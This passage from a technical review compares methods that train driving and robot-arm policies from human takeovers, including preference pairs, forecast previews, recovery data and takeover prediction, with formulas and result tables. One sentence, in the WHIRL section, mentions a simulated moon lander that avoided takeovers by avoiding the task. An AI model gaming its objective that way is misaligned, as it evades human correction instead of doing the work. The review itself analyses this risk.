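| 9 m | Forecast | None | Left is better than straight on |

One step later, the car has started to move left, and the software makes a new forecast from the car's new position. A one-second takeover therefore produces 10 examples for cloning and 50 preference pairs.

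The policy trains on the sum of two losses. The cloning loss covers only the states where the operator was in control:

− average of log π(a_h | s)

The preference loss covers the real and forecast states in the pairs:

− average of log logistic( β · log π(a_h | s) − β · log π(a_n | s) )

The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference between the two probabilities. Cai and colleagues set it to 0.1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy can only steer left or go straight on, and gives these actions probabilities of 5% and 95% in all five states. The cloning loss at 15 metres is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. For each preference pair, the logarithm of 0.05/0.95 is −2.94. Multiplying this by β gives −0.29, and the resulting loss is 0.85. If training reverses the two probabilities, the cloning loss falls to 0.05 and the preference loss to 0.56. The preference loss has a weaker effect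 on the policy than the cloning loss, but it applies in states where there is no human action to clone.

### The missing labels of early takeovers

The pairs are meant to solve a problem that early takeovers create. Because the operator steered left at 15 metres, the car never reached a point 9 metres behind the truck in the same lane, so the recorded takeover has no example of what to do there. The trained policy will end up there if it reacts slightly late. An operator using HG-DAgger waits until the car is in an unsafe state, and so is more likely to leave some examples of how to get out of one.

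PPL fills the gap with guesses, since no one saw the car 9 metres from the truck or judged what it should do there. The gentle turn that the operator made at 15 metres may be too gentle at 9, where the car might also have to brake hard. Copying the turn would then be a mistake, but it is probably still better than driving straight on, and a preference pair expresses only that comparison.

One of the researchers' tests supports this reading. When they trained the policy to copy the operator's actions at the forecast states, it completed only 36% of its test drives, compared with 81% for the full method. Ignoring the forecast states gave 42%. So the forecast states helped only when the researchers trained the policy on which of two actions was better there.

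However, the pairs extend only four steps ahead, which is 0.4 seconds or 6 metres at this speed. If the operator takes over 30 metres from the truck, the first set of pairs covers the lane from 30 metres to 24 and leaves the states closer to the truck unlabelled. The method therefore suits takeovers that come just before the danger. It would need a larger L for a very cautious operator, but the guesses become less reliable as L grows.

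### A bound on the agent's shortfall

Cai and colleagues analyse this trade-off with an upper bound on how much worse the agent can be than the human operator:

J(human) − J(agent) = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

J is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less. O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The other terms are as follows:

- ε is the optimisation error, the amount by which the agent's preference loss exceeds the loss that the human's own policy would have on the same pairs.
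- δ_pref is the labelling error. It measures how far the recorded pairs differ from those the researchers would get if they could ask the operator and the agent for an action in each forecast state.
- δ_dist is the distribution shift between the states in the preference data and the states that the trained agent visits.

The two δ terms are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

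The proof has four steps. First, the agent's shortfall is the sum of what it loses by acting differently from the human in the states it visits. Second, the preference data may come from other states, and correcting for that adds δ_dist. Third, in the states that are in the data, the loss is bounded by the difference between the agent's and the human's policies, which Pinsker's inequality bounds by the square root of the excess preference loss. Fourth, the recorded preference loss may be inaccurate because some labels are wrong, and correcting for that adds δ_pref under the square root.

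The bound assumes that the values of two actions in any state differ by at most a constant U, that the log-probabilities of two actions differ by at most a constant M for both the human and the agent, and that β is small. Oddly, the assumption about M means that, with M = 3, the human has to be at least a twentieth as likely to drive straight into the truck as to steer round it. Allowing for a more sensible driver requires a larger M, which weakens the bound.

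The full form shows by how much:

U/(1 − γ) × [ √( (ε + 4(βM + log 2) · δ_pref) / 2β + βM²/8 ) + 2δ_dist ]

where γ is the discount factor. No agent can fall short of the human by more than U/(1 − γ) anyway, so the bound is informative only if the part in square brackets is below 1. Take β = 0.1 and M = 3, and suppose that the training is perfect (ε = 0) and the states match exactly (δ_dist = 0). A labelling error of 0.05 then brings the bracket to 1.05. With perfect labels it is still 0.34, because the term βM²/8, which the short form omits, doesn't depend on the data.

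A real car's position and steering angle vary continuously. By this measure, a finite list of examples has no overlap with a continuous distribution, so both δ terms, taken literally, equal 1. The bound is better for describing which errors matter than for estimating how large they are.

### Why L has a best middle value

The two δ terms pull L in opposite directions. With a larger L, the preference data includes more of the states that an unsupervised agent would blunder into, so δ_dist should fall. But the operator's action comes from further and further back, so δ_pref rises. Here are some invented numbers, with ε = 0 and the constants left out:

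| L | δ_dist | δ_pref | √δ_pref + δ_dist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

In the driving simulator, test success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. Cai and colleagues used L = 4 for a simulated robot arm wiping a whiteboard and L = 6 for one fitting a metal ring over a peg. The best value of L seems to depend on the task, and the bound doesn't predict it. Someone with a new task would have to find it by trial and error, which requires additional training runs.

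The argument that δ_dist falls as L grows is also limited to agents that still drive toward trucks. An agent that has learned to keep away from them no longer visits the forecast states, so adding more of those states makes the data less like its own driving. This mismatch is included as error in the bound, but it may not matter in practice, since the agent has by then learned from the pairs to avoid trucks.

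### Proxy Value Propagation

The main method that Cai and colleagues compare theirs with also tries to get more out of each takeover. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train a function Q(s, a) to estimate how good each action is, without using any reward. When the operator takes over, the operator's action gets a target value of +1 and the action the agent wanted to take gets −1. For all recorded steps, including those where the agent drove alone, training also reduces the squared difference

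( Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′) )²

where s′ is the next state. This is the Q-learning rule with the reward left out. It passes the values backwards in time, from the moment of a takeover to the steps that led up to it. PPL instead carries the operator's judgement forwards, into states that the car did not reach.

In the team's own tests in MetaDrive, the agent reached its destination in 86% of test drives after 40,000 steps, of which a person controlled 14,600. Without passing values backwards, the success rate was only 22%. HG-DAgger's was less than 5%, even though a person controlled the car for 39,000 of its 51,000 steps.

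### Driving results with human operators

Cai and colleagues gave each method a much smaller budget of 10,000 steps, which took about 12 minutes with PPL. They then tested the trained agents without supervision on new roads.

| Method | Steps under human control | Test success | Share of the route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 90% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% | 71% |
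| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% | 70% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% | 62% |

Thrifty-DAgger and Ensemble-DAgger trigger requests for help based on the agent's uncertainty and other signals. Intervention Weighted Regression is a form of behaviour cloning that learns from takeovers. Two other takeover methods did worse than all those in the table. Behaviour cloning from 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination, while the human drivers succeeded 95% of the time.

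PPL beat Proxy Value Propagation by 30 percentage points with about 40% less human driving. The standard deviations over repeated runs were 7 and 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. However, the comparison measures how fast the methods learn, not how good they eventually get. With four times as many steps, Proxy Value Propagation did better in its own tests than PPL did here.

### Which parts of the method matter

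Cai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of PPL to find out where the improvement comes from. In these tests, a trained neural network acted as the operator. The network completed 83% of drives on its own, so an agent that copied it was unlikely to do much better.

| Version of PPL | Test success after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Forecasts from a simple physics model | 78% |
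| Cloning loss only | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |
| Random action in place of the expert's in each pair | 45% |
| Random action in place of the agent's in each pair | 38% |

The preference pairs nearly double the success rate but are useless on their own. This makes sense because the preference loss depends only on the ratio between two probabilities. A policy can lower this loss by making the agent's old action very unlikely, even if it then usually takes neither action. The cloning loss keeps the policy close to the expert's actions.

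The form of the preference loss matters too. Direct Preference Optimization, a loss best known from training language models, worked about as well (80%), but it needed a reference policy, which the researchers cloned from 10,000 expert demonstrations. Two other preference losses gave 35% and 32%, worse than using no preference loss. Copying an operator's judgement onto forecast states therefore doesn't reliably improve results by itself, at least without retuning each loss.

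The test with the physics model is encouraging for use outside simulators. The standard version of PPL runs a copy of the simulator to make its forecasts, which is impossible on a real road. The physics model calculates only the car's own motion and assumes all other traffic stands still. This assumption is crude in heavy traffic, but over one second it made the result only three percentage points worse.

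The researchers also added random noise to the forecast states. PPL still beat every other method in driving and whiteboard wiping when the noise was as much as 25% of the size of the state vector, and in the ring task when it was up to 12.5%. Random noise is a fairly mild test, because it pushes forecasts in all directions and partly averages out. A predictor that always expects the car to stop sooner than it does would produce the same wrong label every time. (Learned forecasts can go wrong in other ways, such as showing objects that move impossibly.)

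### Do the results show a benefit of anticipation?

PPL combines a preview that lets the operator step in early with a training rule that uses forecast states, and the results could come from either.

In the experiments with simulated experts, the differences between methods come from the training rule, because every agent had an expert that looked equally far ahead. For every method, the expert took over for the next second whenever the forecast path contained a crash, left the road or was too slow. In the two robot tasks, it took over whenever the forecast reward was too low.

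| Task | PPL | Proxy Value Propagation | The expert itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 80%, from 1,200 expert steps out of 6,000 | 56%, from 2,500 out of 10,000 | 83% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 80%, from 200 out of 2,000 | 58%, from 2,300 out of 4,000 | 84% |
| Fitting a ring over a peg | 51%, from 48,000 out of 200,000 | 35%, from 49,000 out of 200,000 | 60% |

These results support the training rule, but they don't show that stepping in early is better than stepping in late, because no simulated expert stepped in late. PPL with only the cloning loss gives a rough idea of what early takeovers achieve without the preference pairs. Its success rate was 42%, below the 56% that Proxy Value Propagation reached with the same takeover rule.

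The software might also be able to make the pairs for an operator who had no preview and reacted late, because it makes them after the takeover has begun, from a forecast that the operator doesn't have to see. Fewer labels would be missing in that case, so the benefit might be smaller. The experiments don't include this combination.

Anticipation could have had more effect in the experiments with people, but these experiments can't isolate it. The participants were five students in their twenties with driving licences and experience of video games. They practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row, and were told to take over only when the forecast path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. Cai and colleagues do not report whether participants also saw the forecast when they trained agents with the other methods. If they did, the comparison again measures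 only the effect of the training rule; otherwise, it also includes the effect of the preview. The paper also doesn't give the order in which participants used the methods, and they may have improved as they trained more agents.

The reduction in human driving is also weak evidence that the preview helps. With people, PPL needed about 40% fewer human-controlled steps than Proxy Value Propagation. With simulated experts, who followed the same takeover rule for both methods, it needed 28% fewer over the same 10,000 steps. Much of the reduction may occur because an agent that learns faster needs less correction.

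Cai and colleagues also say PPL reduces the operator's mental workload, since the operator no longer has to guess where the car is going. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Counting human-controlled steps leaves out the effort of watching, and the operator still had to watch all 10,000 steps and check a line of dots as well as the traffic. Peng and colleagues had already measured workload in such an experiment by asking people to rate how stressful each training method was, on a scale where 5 meant the least stress. Proxy Value Propagation scored 4.7 and HG-DAgger 3.2, partly because jerky, unpredictable agents were tiring to supervise.

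There is also little evidence on accidents during training, where anticipation should help most. Cai and colleagues plot the safety cost of PPL's training but give no comparable figures for the other methods. Peng and colleagues do report crashes during training, and their figures suggest that a method can learn quickly without being the safest to supervise. Proxy Value Propagation produced a far better driver than HG-DAgger but had about 77 crashes, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger.

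To separate the effects of the preview and the training rule, researchers would have to test each with and without the other. Jiang and colleagues studied proactive correction with real robots, and point out that earlier work had considered only simulated tasks.

### Moving late takeovers earlier in the data

Early corrections can also come from operators who react late. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,162 takeovers by drivers of automated cars in three Chinese cities. Some drivers stepped in too late, and others stepped in when the car's plan was fine. A policy that simply copies these drivers also learns to react late.

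The team therefore edited the recordings. Suppose a driver starts to swerve round a pedestrian three seconds into the recorded path. To make the swerve come two seconds earlier, the software drops the first two seconds of the path and moves the rest back to the car's current position, so the car starts to swerve after one second. The software makes five such versions, shifted by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and adds variations of the car's own plans in case the takeover was unnecessary.

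Some shifted paths are bad, because a turn that was right at one point on the road may hit the kerb if made thirty metres earlier. A second neural network therefore scores all the candidates. The software replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if another path scores clearly higher. It replaced the path at about a third of the recorded moments in those periods. The driving model then trains on the edited data.

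The researchers tested the models on nearly 600 difficult situations that they had reconstructed from other recordings.

| Training | Situations handled successfully |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70.9% |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.3% |
| Copying the edited takeovers | 81.6% |

In one case, the original model braked too gently for a pedestrian and hit them, while the retrained model braked earlier and harder and stopped in time. In a separate test, letting the software move corrections further in time seemed to raise the success rate, which was about 75% with shifts of up to half a second, 76% with up to a second and a half, and 81% with up to two and a half seconds. Other vehicles in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the tests don't show how real traffic would respond to the earlier manoeuvres.

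Ren and colleagues are sceptical of preference pairs that compare a human's driving with a plan the car never carried out, since no one knows how the plan would have ended. When they trained their scoring network on such pairs, the success rate was 76.3%, compared with 81.4% for their method on the same cases. The objection also applies to PPL in principle, but less strongly, because the plans in Ren and colleagues' pairs covered six seconds, while PPL's pairs cover 0.4 seconds. Ren and colleagues' pairs also treated late human corrections as the good examples.

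This result weakens the case for using proactive operators as a source of training data. If software can work out afterwards when a driver should have acted, an agent can learn to act early from drivers who reacted too late. But someone still has to foresee an accident at the time to prevent it, because editing the recording afterwards only helps with training.

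## Training experiments on physical robots

### How PHIL collects corrections

To prevent an accident on a real robot, an operator needs a forecast while the robot is moving, but there is usually no simulator to compute one. PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), a method by Jiang and colleagues, gets the forecast from the robot's policy. It works with policies that plan a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk, so the operator can see movements the policy has already chosen. The preview Cai and colleagues used in the driving simulator, by contrast, showed only what would happen if the car kept repeating one action.

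The robot is a single arm with a two-fingered gripper, and it carries out 20 actions a second. Every half second, the policy plans the next 30 actions from its camera images and the arm's position. The robot executes the first 10 and then switches to the new plan. The operator wears a headset that draws the whole 1.5-second plan in the workspace as two coloured trails, one for each fingertip. The trails show where the gripper will go, how it will turn and whether it will be open.

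If the operator does nothing, only the first half-second of the preview is certain to happen, because the next plan may be different. Most people need longer than that to notice a problem and react, so they usually have to act on the later part of the preview, which could still change. As a result, they will sometimes take over from a robot that was about to correct itself.

Suppose the robot should put a carrot in a pot, and the trails lead to the pot before the gripper has picked up the carrot. The operator holds down a trigger on a hand controller and steers the arm to the carrot. Meanwhile the policy still makes a new plan every half-second, and the headset displays it, but the robot doesn't execute it. When a plan looks right, the operator releases the trigger and the policy takes over again.

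The software treats each plan that the operator saw and did not accept as rejected. It pairs the plan with the 30 actions that the robot actually carried out from the same moment. If the takeover starts with a new plan and lasts two seconds, it produces three preference pairs:

| Time of the plan | Preferred actions | Who chose the preferred actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Those executed from 0 to 1.5 s | The operator |
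| 0.5 s | Those executed from 0.5 to 2 s | The operator |
| 1 s | Those executed from 1 to 2.5 s | The operator for 1 s, then the policy |
| 1.5 s | None, because the operator accepted this plan | |

The third pair includes half a second of the policy's own behaviour in the correction. This is reasonable if the operator was right to hand back control, but nobody checks whether they were.

### The pairwise loss

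Cai and colleagues' preference loss uses the probability that the policy gives to each action. Many robot policies can't easily supply one. A diffusion policy, for example, produces a plan by starting with random numbers and removing the noise in several passes. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the policy's ordinary training error, ℓ(A, c), which is low if action chunk A is typical of what the policy would do in context c. The context consists of the camera images, the arm's position and the instruction. For a rejected plan A⁻ and the executed correction A⁺, they define

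Δ = ℓ(A⁻, c) − ℓ(A⁺, c)

and train the policy to minimise

cloning loss on the original demonstrations − λ · average of log logistic( β · Δ )

where λ sets the weight of the preference term and β sets how sharply it responds to Δ. If ℓ is the negative log-probability, the preference term is the same as Cai and colleagues' loss.

For example, if β is 5 and the error is 0.2 on the rejected plan and 0.6 on the correction, then β · Δ is −2 and the preference loss is 2.13. If training swaps the two errors, the loss falls to 0.13. But the loss also falls to 0.13 if the error on the rejected plan rises to 1.0 while the error on the correction stays at 0.6. In that case, the policy is no closer to the correction. Cai and colleagues' loss has the same weakness, but they also clone the operator's actions. PHIL clones only the original demonstrations, so the corrections affect the policy only through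 the preference loss.

PHIL's pairs involve less guesswork than those in Predictive Preference Learning, which copies the operator's action onto forecast states where it may no longer be right. Both halves of a PHIL pair start from a state the robot was actually in, and the preferred half records what happened next. However, PHIL's pairs cover fewer situations. If the operator stops the arm before it knocks over the pot, no pair shows what to do once the gripper is touching the pot. PHIL also produces far fewer pairs than Predictive Preference Learning, which would produce 100 from a two-second takeover in the driving simulator.

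Ren and colleagues object to such comparisons because nobody knows how an unexecuted plan would have ended. The objection also applies to PHIL, but it seems less serious there because the operator saw each plan and had to judge only 1.5 seconds of it.

### Success rates with PHIL

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a lemon in a drawer, and cooking a carrot, which meant moving the pot to the stove, putting the carrot in and closing the lid. They used a small diffusion policy and X-VLA, a larger model pretrained to turn images and written instructions into robot actions. Each policy first learned from 3 to 30 demonstrations. An operator then supervised it for five episodes without the headset and five with it, and could take over several times in each episode. After further training, each policy attempted its task 25 times without help.

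| Training | Diffusion policy, average success | X-VLA, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| HG-DAgger, reactive corrections | 44.0% | 57.8% |
| Residual policy, reactive corrections | 51.0% | Not tested |
| PHIL, proactive corrections | 70.3% | 76.9% |

The residual policy learns an adjustment to add to the original policy's actions. For the diffusion policy, PHIL's average lead was 19 percentage points over the residual policy, the best alternative, and 26 over HG-DAgger. Individual results varied a lot. With 30 demonstrations, X-VLA reached 100% on the lemon task with PHIL and 80% with HG-DAgger, but on the carrot task the two methods tied with both 10 and 30 demonstrations.

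These results are impressive for only five episodes of supervision. However, PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the corrections and the loss, and the table doesn't show which difference helped.

### Separating the corrections from the loss

Jiang and colleagues tested each loss with each kind of correction, using the diffusion policy trained on the fewest demonstrations. The mixed data combine two proactive episodes with three reactive ones.

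| Loss | Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | Reactive | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | Proactive | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Cloning (HG-DAgger) | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Preference (PHIL) | Reactive | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
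| Preference (PHIL) | Proactive | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Preference (PHIL) | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

With cloning, proactive corrections did no better than reactive ones on the banana task, worse on the towel task and better on the other two. The average difference was three successes in 100 attempts, which could easily be chance. With the preference loss, proactive corrections did better on all four tasks, by an average of 23 percentage points. The preference loss did no better than cloning when the corrections were reactive, so PHIL's advantage depends on both the preference loss and the proactive data.

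With 25 attempts per cell, most of the individual comparisons are weak evidence. Two policies that both succeed half the time would differ by 16 points or more in about a third of such tests, so the 8-point difference on the banana is uninformative. The 23-point average difference over 100 attempts is too large to attribute to chance in testing, but chance in data collection is harder to rule out. For each task, all the proactive results come from the same five episodes, and all the reactive results from another five. Jiang and colleagues don't state how many people supervised the robot, so one person's habits may have shaped all the episodes.

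The headset is a more serious problem, because operators wore it only in the proactive condition, and it could have improved the data even if they hadn't stepped in early. PHIL assumes that an operator who keeps steering is rejecting the policy's current plan, which is plausible when the operator can see the plan through a headset. An operator without one may keep steering because they don't know that the policy now has a good plan, and the software will record that plan as rejected. Cloning ignores rejected plans, so these mistakes would hurt only the preference loss, which is the pattern in the table. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every operator the headset and ask half of them to wait for a visible error.

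Cloning scored best on every task when trained on the mixed data, but the preference loss trained on the same data did worse than the original policy on three of the four tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the benefit of mixing depends on the loss. Perhaps the corrections contradict each other. After a missed grasp, a reactive correction favours backing away over moving forward, while a proactive correction from a similar position may favour moving forward. A policy trained by cloning can learn both movements as alternatives, but the preference loss makes whichever one the operator rejected less likely. Whatever the cause, PHIL seems fragile in practice, because real operators sometimes step in late. Cloning with mixed data came within two points of PHIL's average and needed no rejected plans.

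### Previews without a moving robot

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the preview the same and varied what people did with it. Users carry a handheld gripper with a smartphone attached. The phone sends its camera images to the policy and displays the policy's predicted path as a row of virtual coins. No robot moves, so users are always correcting behaviour that has not happened.

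In a block-sorting test, users of one version started from random positions and followed the predicted path until the policy succeeded or went wrong. Users of the other version could request a new prediction at any time, look for weaknesses and start correcting earlier. After 50 corrections of each kind, the two policies scored almost the same (5.25 and 5.30), so looking for problems in advance did not make each correction more informative. It did reduce the time needed for each useful correction from 76 seconds to 39. The similar scores fit the finding that proactive corrections were little better than reactive ones under cloning.

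In *SteerUMI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing operators a policy's predicted paths. Operators carried out two-handed tasks with handheld grippers while the policy predicted what it would have done. Some saw the predicted paths in a headset and others did not. Two policies then learned by imitation, one from each group's corrections, using the same amount of data.

| Task | Success before this round | After corrections without the display | After corrections with the display |
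|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Stacking cubes | 40% | 15% | 55% |

Corrections made without the display left the policy worse than before. Xu and colleagues argue that these operators solved the tasks in their own way, and that learning very different movements disrupted what the policy could already do. Fang and colleagues saw a similar decline in towel folding. Corrections from an expert who had watched videos of the robot's failures lowered the policy's score from 0.73 to 0.50, while corrections from users who could see the current policy's predictions raised it to 0.88.

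A display helped much more here than in Jiang and colleagues' cloning experiment, probably because Jiang and colleagues' reactive operators could watch the real robot, while Xu and colleagues' operators could not see what the policy would do without the display. Xu and colleagues' display also marked places where the policy had gone wrong earlier and came with instructions to stay near the predicted paths, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the forecast.

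Results from both systems suggest that people can correct a policy without running it on a robot. In block sorting, Fang and colleagues' policy scored 0.91 after 50 corrections, compared with 0.88 for a policy corrected on a real robot, and each correction took 56 seconds instead of 92. In cube stacking, Xu and colleagues' policy scored slightly lower after three rounds than one trained with HG-DAgger on a real robot (85% against 88% of the available points). It reached 94% after a fourth round, and collecting the data still took less time. Keeping the policy off the robot during data collection is also clearly safer, because the policy can't break anything.

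Fang and colleagues note that a drawn path can't reliably reveal problems of force or friction. The trails in PHIL's headset would look the same whether the gripper was about to hold the carrot or let it slip. Operators with a preview probably have to react to such failures as they happen, like operators without one.

### Unnecessary recoveries

Jiang and colleagues checked whether reactive corrections teach policies to recover when nothing has gone wrong. They counted unnecessary recoveries, in which the robot moved as if recovering (for example, by backing away from the carrot) although it had made no error.

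In 120 successful episodes, HG-DAgger policies trained on reactive corrections made 214 unnecessary recoveries, or nearly two per episode. Those trained on proactive corrections made 21 in another 120 successful episodes. Corrections made up about a fifth of the training data in both cases, so the difference comes from what the corrections contained, not how many there were. PHIL policies showed the same pattern.

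The amount of reactive data also affected how often the policies made unnecessary recoveries. When each policy had the fewest demonstrations, corrections made up 30% of the data on average, and there were 92 unnecessary recoveries in 40 episodes. With the most demonstrations, corrections averaged 12% of the data, and there were 48 unnecessary recoveries. Some of this decline may reflect better policies.

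This is the best evidence that proactive corrections change how a policy behaves and not just how often it succeeds. But someone had to judge whether each movement was necessary, and knowing which policy was running could easily have influenced that judgment. The count also covers only successful episodes, so it can't show whether policies trained on proactive corrections fail more often because they can't recover when they need to.

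### The value of recovery data

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, argue that robots get too few recoveries in their training data. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, fewer than 4% of episodes contained one. Their case rests on the value of trying again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the robot can always get back to a good starting position, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

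1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 60%, at least one of three attempts succeeds 94% of the time. The benefit multiplies over a long task. A robot that has to complete five stages in a row would succeed 8% of the time with one attempt per stage and 72% with three.

Recovering should also be easier to learn than succeeding. The robot has to hit a narrow target to put a hanger into a shirt collar, but it only has to hold the hanger somewhere above the shirt to get ready for another attempt.

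Hu and colleagues therefore gave their operators two rules. Under the first, an operator who takes over moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current stage. Under the second, the episode ends there, because the later stages would otherwise start from positions the policy had not reached by itself. To help operators follow the first rule, the screen shows a heat map of where the grippers had been during the original demonstrations.

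After training on five hours of data, a two-armed robot hung up a shirt in 78% of 60 attempts. Earlier systems reached 75% with about 89 hours of data and 64% with 116 hours, though on different robots. On the same robot, the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations, and it consistently outperformed HG-DAgger.

They also found that success rose linearly with the average number of recoveries per successful run. This doesn't prove that the recoveries caused the success, because the policies that recovered more often came from later rounds and had more training data of every kind. Successful runs also took longer, and the count of recoveries includes both useful and unnecessary ones.

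The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the timing of a takeover is a separate choice from what the operator then demonstrates. Hu and colleagues told operators to step in when failure appeared imminent, so their recordings often combine an early takeover with a deliberate recovery. In Hu and colleagues' simulated assembly task, operators without the first rule produced three to ten times as much correction as recovery, so reactive takeovers don't automatically provide many recoveries either.

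How much recovery data a policy needs probably depends on the task. An unnecessary recovery in a tabletop task wastes a few seconds. None of those Jiang and colleagues counted prevented success, but they counted only successful runs. A car that swerved back for no reason could cause an accident. Recovery data are most useful in long, fiddly tasks where first attempts often fail. A policy also needs enough examples to learn when to recover, and five episodes may be too few. The strong results for cloning with mixed data suggest that a mix works better than either kind alone, although no one has tested different proportions.

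### Learning to predict takeovers

An agent can also learn from takeovers which states to avoid. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a system that predicts when the operator will be in control and steers the policy away from those states. The operator's feedback is reactive, and the anticipation happens inside the agent.

The robot is an arm with a four-fingered hand that has 16 joints. It starts with a policy cloned from 15 to 30 demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then trains a second network that makes small adjustments to the cloned policy's actions. The operator watches, presses a foot pedal to take over, and controls the hand with a glove. At every step, the software records whether the pedal is active.

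From these recordings, WHIRL trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. (Some other systems let people make corrections inside such a model, but WHIRL's operator corrects the real robot.) The model scores each action by

J = r̂ − 1.0 · d̂ − 0.4 · p̂ − 1.0 · u

The terms are as follows:

- r̂ is the predicted reward, with 10 points for completing the task and −0.01 for any other step.
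- d̂ is the predicted probability that the attempt will end, for example because the hand drops the object.
- p̂ is the predicted probability that the operator will be in control at the next step.
- u is the amount by which five copies of the model disagree about the next state. It is high in unfamiliar situations.

Suppose the hand can close quickly or carefully around a plastic brick. These numbers are invented:

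| Grip | r̂ | d̂ | p̂ | u | Score without p̂ | Full score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Careful | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The takeover term makes the agent favour the careful grip over the quick one. Operators usually step in before an attempt has failed completely, so p̂ can discourage a risky action earlier than d̂ can. The training objective combines the score with the action's long-term value and a penalty for straying far from the cloned policy. The score counts for less when u is high.

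The robot takes 20 steps a second, so the model predicts only one step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. If a takeover lasts two seconds, the operator steps in at one of its 40 steps and is already in control for the other 39. The model therefore learns which states occur under human control in general, including states in which a rescue is already going well.

### Results with WHIRL

Yin and colleagues compared four policies on five tasks. Each policy had 30 attempts at the first three tasks and 20 at the others, with no help from the operator.

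| Task | Cloned policy | Reinforcement learning without takeovers | Reinforcement learning with takeovers | WHIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 67% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Pick up a LEGO brick | 63% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
| Pick up and place an object | 43% | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| Open a drawer | 55% | 70% | 75% | 95% |
| Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | 35% | 65% | 60% | 85% |

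WHIRL beat reinforcement learning with takeovers by 17 to 30 percentage points. The differences are statistically significant for the first three tasks, without correcting for the five tests, and suggestive for the two drawer tasks. The two middle columns are nearly the same, so takeovers made almost no difference to final success without the world model. They may still have protected the robot during training.

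WHIRL also needed less human control than ordinary reinforcement learning as training went on. The largest reduction was in the drawer-opening task. Over the last five episodes, the operator controlled 11.3% of the steps with ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.8% with WHIRL, a reduction of 84%. The absolute difference is small because an episode lasts at most 22.5 seconds. Over all five episodes, the operator was in control for at most about 13 seconds with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2 seconds with WHIRL, so a single long rescue could account for most of the gap. In the three picking tasks, human control eventually fell to zero with both methods, but it did so sooner with WHIRL.

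To test whether takeover prediction was responsible, the researchers set the weight on p̂ to zero in the brick and drawer-opening tasks and kept the rest of the world model. In both tasks, the operator had to intervene for longer than with full WHIRL. Removing the whole world model slowed progress further. Takeover prediction therefore seems to reduce the need for takeovers, although it made results in the drawer task slightly worse at first, before the model had seen enough examples.

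The ablation measured human control, not final success, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in the table comes from takeover prediction. The world model also helps train the network that estimates long-term value, which could account for much of the gain.

An agent could learn to avoid takeovers by avoiding the task, as Pronovost and colleagues' simulated moon lander did when it stayed away from the ground. The high success rates show that WHIRL did not have this problem. Its agent also earns a reward for finishing the task, which gives it an incentive to enter states where takeovers are common.

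All of these results come from one operator and one training run per method and task. The significance tests therefore compare particular trained policies, and a second run of the same method might have turned out differently. The operator also knew which method was running, which could have influenced the takeovers during training and hence the measure of human control. This knowledge could not directly affect the success rates, because the policies were tested without the pedal.

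### Habit and risk in takeovers

Yin and colleagues warn that a takeover predictor learns what the operator does, which reflects habit, attention and instructions as well as real danger. To limit this, they allowed the operator to take over only if the robot was about to leave its permitted area, had dropped the object or had lost its grip. This rule, which forbade pre-emptive corrections, made the labels more consistent, but it also means that nobody has tested WHIRL with proactive takeovers. Such takeovers would give the agent an earlier signal, but would also label some states dangerous even though the agent would have succeeded in them.

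Other studies suggest that the warning is justified. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. A predictor trained on novices' interventions would therefore classify more of the map as risky. People's actions after stepping in are also unreliable. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and task.

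The effect on WHIRL could be substantial. Suppose a cautious operator takes control 30% of the time when the hand is near the edge of a table, and a relaxed one 5% of the time. The takeover penalty would differ by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which is as much as the agent would gain from being one percentage point more likely to complete the task at that step. Yin and colleagues accept that they might need to recalibrate the system for a much more or less cautious operator.

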